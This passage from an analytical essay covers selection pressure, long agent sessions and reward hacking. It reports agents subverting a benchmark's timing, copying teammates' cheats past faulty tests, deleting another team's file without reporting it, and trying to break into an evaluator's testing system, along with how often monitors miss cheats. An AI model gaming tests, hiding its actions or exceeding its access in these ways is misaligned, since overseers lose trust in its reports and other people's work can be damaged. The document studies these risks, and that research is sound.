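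An unbounded score gives agents an even stronger reason to attack the measurement. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents had to make a language model run faster without making it much less accurate. One submission reported 118 million tokens per second because it had subverted the timing. It passed the accuracy check because its model answered 122 of 500 questions correctly, just above the minimum of 121.6.

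Long sessions also let an agent reuse an exploit it found earlier, which independent attempts can't do. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of games while remembering the earlier ones. Three of the five models cheated, often only after several games, and a model that had cheated once almost always did so again. Part of this pattern may come from differences between runs, since a run prone to cheating will both start cheating and continue.

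### Teams that share their work

When several agents read each other's work, one agent's exploit can spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct program could pass it. Their instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. The table combines results from several of the experiments:

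| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| An empty record, in a team of 256 | 1% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected program. In another experiment, telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't told this.

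Team size had almost no effect on individual agents while the shared record was empty. A large team can still produce a bad result if it uses a faulty test to choose its answer. At the 1% rate in the table, at least one of 256 independent agents would cheat about 92% of the time, and only the agents that cheated would pass the test. Communication adds a separate risk, because once one agent cheats, the others are more likely to cheat too.

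To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one agent in each network was set to cheat in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents tested cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

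The behavior also depends on the model. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that a faulty test had accepted, and it reported the test every time. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why models differ. The experiments used deliberately faulty tests, and most started with a planted cheat, so they don't show how often cheating begins in ordinary teams.

As with the Navier–Stokes team, the number of agents that share their work can't serve as the $n$ of best-of-n.

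### An equivalent n for a long session

A long session has no countable $n$, but its results can still be compared with those of independent sampling. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, do this with Elo ratings, which chess uses to turn win rates into a scale. If no scores tie, the best of $n$ independent attempts beats the best of $m$ others with probability $n/(n+m)$, because each of the $n+m$ attempts is equally likely to be the best overall. In the Elo formula this gives a rating difference of

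$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}.$$

Independent sampling therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in computation, on any task. An agent that gains 600 points has improved as much as independent sampling would with about 32 times as many attempts.

Liu and colleagues ran four agent systems on 14 open-ended programming and research problems, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Their progress later slowed, and in the combined results all four were gaining less by the largest budgets than independent sampling would. Human experts in programming contests kept improving for days and eventually overtook the agents.

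On one packing problem, three medium-length sessions beat a single long one by 264 points with the same total number of tokens. They also beat ten short sessions by 355 points. Independent sampling would need about 4.6 times as much computation to gain 264 points and about 7.7 times as much to gain 355.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that an agent's optimization keeps getting more powerful as its session gets longer. But the equivalent $n$ measures only the agent's score on the task and doesn't limit how much more likely a rare action becomes. An agent with an equivalent $n$ of 32 could get its high score from an exploit that the model would almost never write on its first attempt.

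### Comparing cheating rates between models

Differences between models are much larger than most of the measured effects of extra reasoning. Gray Swan, a safety-testing startup, launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

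The models differ in size and training as well as in how much computation they use, so this range can't show the effect of computation alone. A lightly trained model that reasons briefly might cheat more than a carefully trained one that reasons for an hour, even if longer reasoning made both cheat more. To isolate the effect, a tester would have to run each model on the same scenarios at several effort levels, and then vary the number of attempts separately.

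Rankings also change from test to test. The seven models with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of seven models, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes much of the variation in cheating to how developers trained each model. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. One model, given a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing system. Selecting among finished answers would not have prevented that attempt.

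### Parallel attempts in products

AI labs have combined attempts in several ways. Wilson's (2026) notes to a podcast about benchmark cheating, *What I learned from cheating clankers*, list Anthropic's announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for parallel selection in coding. They also list OpenAI's page on GPT-5.6 for its single-model and "Ultra" configurations, and Anthropic's page on Claude Sonnet 5.5 for its use of subagents as reviewers.

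The cap stays at $n$ if a reviewer only picks a winner among independent attempts, but there is no cap if the reviewer's comments lead to a revision. A customer can't tell which case applies from a name such as "Ultra" or an effort setting. To calculate the cap, an outsider would need to know the number of attempts, whether they share information, and whether the system edits or merges the winner. To judge the likely quality of the answers, they would also need to know what score is used to select them.

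### Setting limits

The simplest limit is a maximum $n$ for each request. This limit should include regenerated answers, because a user who regenerates a best-of-8 answer ten times and keeps the favourite has chosen from 80 draws. The cap on any output's probability relative to the base model is then 80. A developer who wants more samples can instead fix this cap, $M$, in Sriraman and Block's top-fraction rule.

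For agents, a developer can run several separate sessions and select among their results once, at the end. With three sessions, no outcome becomes more than three times as likely as in a single session. This cap doesn't limit what happens within a session, so the developer still has to measure how often one session goes wrong. Liu and colleagues' packing result suggests that this arrangement can sometimes also improve performance. Keeping rejected cheats out of shared records would help too, since Vaid's agents copied cheats that a reviewer had already rejected.

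Auditing the selector means checking the answers it picks at the $n$ the product uses. Hidden tests like those in *SpecBench* can show whether visible scores still track quality. Automated monitors are less dependable on complex work. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, they caught 86–89% of cheats on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software tasks. Asking the model doesn't replace these checks, because the models AISI tested described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

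A monitor also has to be better when it screens many attempts. Suppose 5% of attempts cheat and the monitor catches 65% of them. A single attempt then has a 1.75% chance of being an undetected cheat. Among 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one undetected cheat is 83%, and the system will return one if cheats score highest.

Competition makes such limits harder to keep. If two companies use equally good models and the same score, the one that draws twice as many samples wins two thirds of head-to-head comparisons on that score, and one that draws ten times as many wins 91%. A company that lowers $n$ on its own therefore does visibly worse on benchmarks, while customers have almost no way to see the reduction in rare harms. AISI warns that faster release cycles may also leave outside evaluators too little time to check results properly.

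Companies also have reasons to limit $n$. Computation costs rise in proportion to it, and customers may notice once true quality starts to fall. A shared limit would hurt each company less than limiting itself alone, because the chance of winning, $n/(n+m)$, depends only on the ratio of $n$ to $m$. If both companies halve their samples, their chances stay the same. But a shared limit would give companies a reason to move computation into longer reasoning, communicating agents or more reinforcement learning, which change the outputs in ways $n$ doesn't measure.
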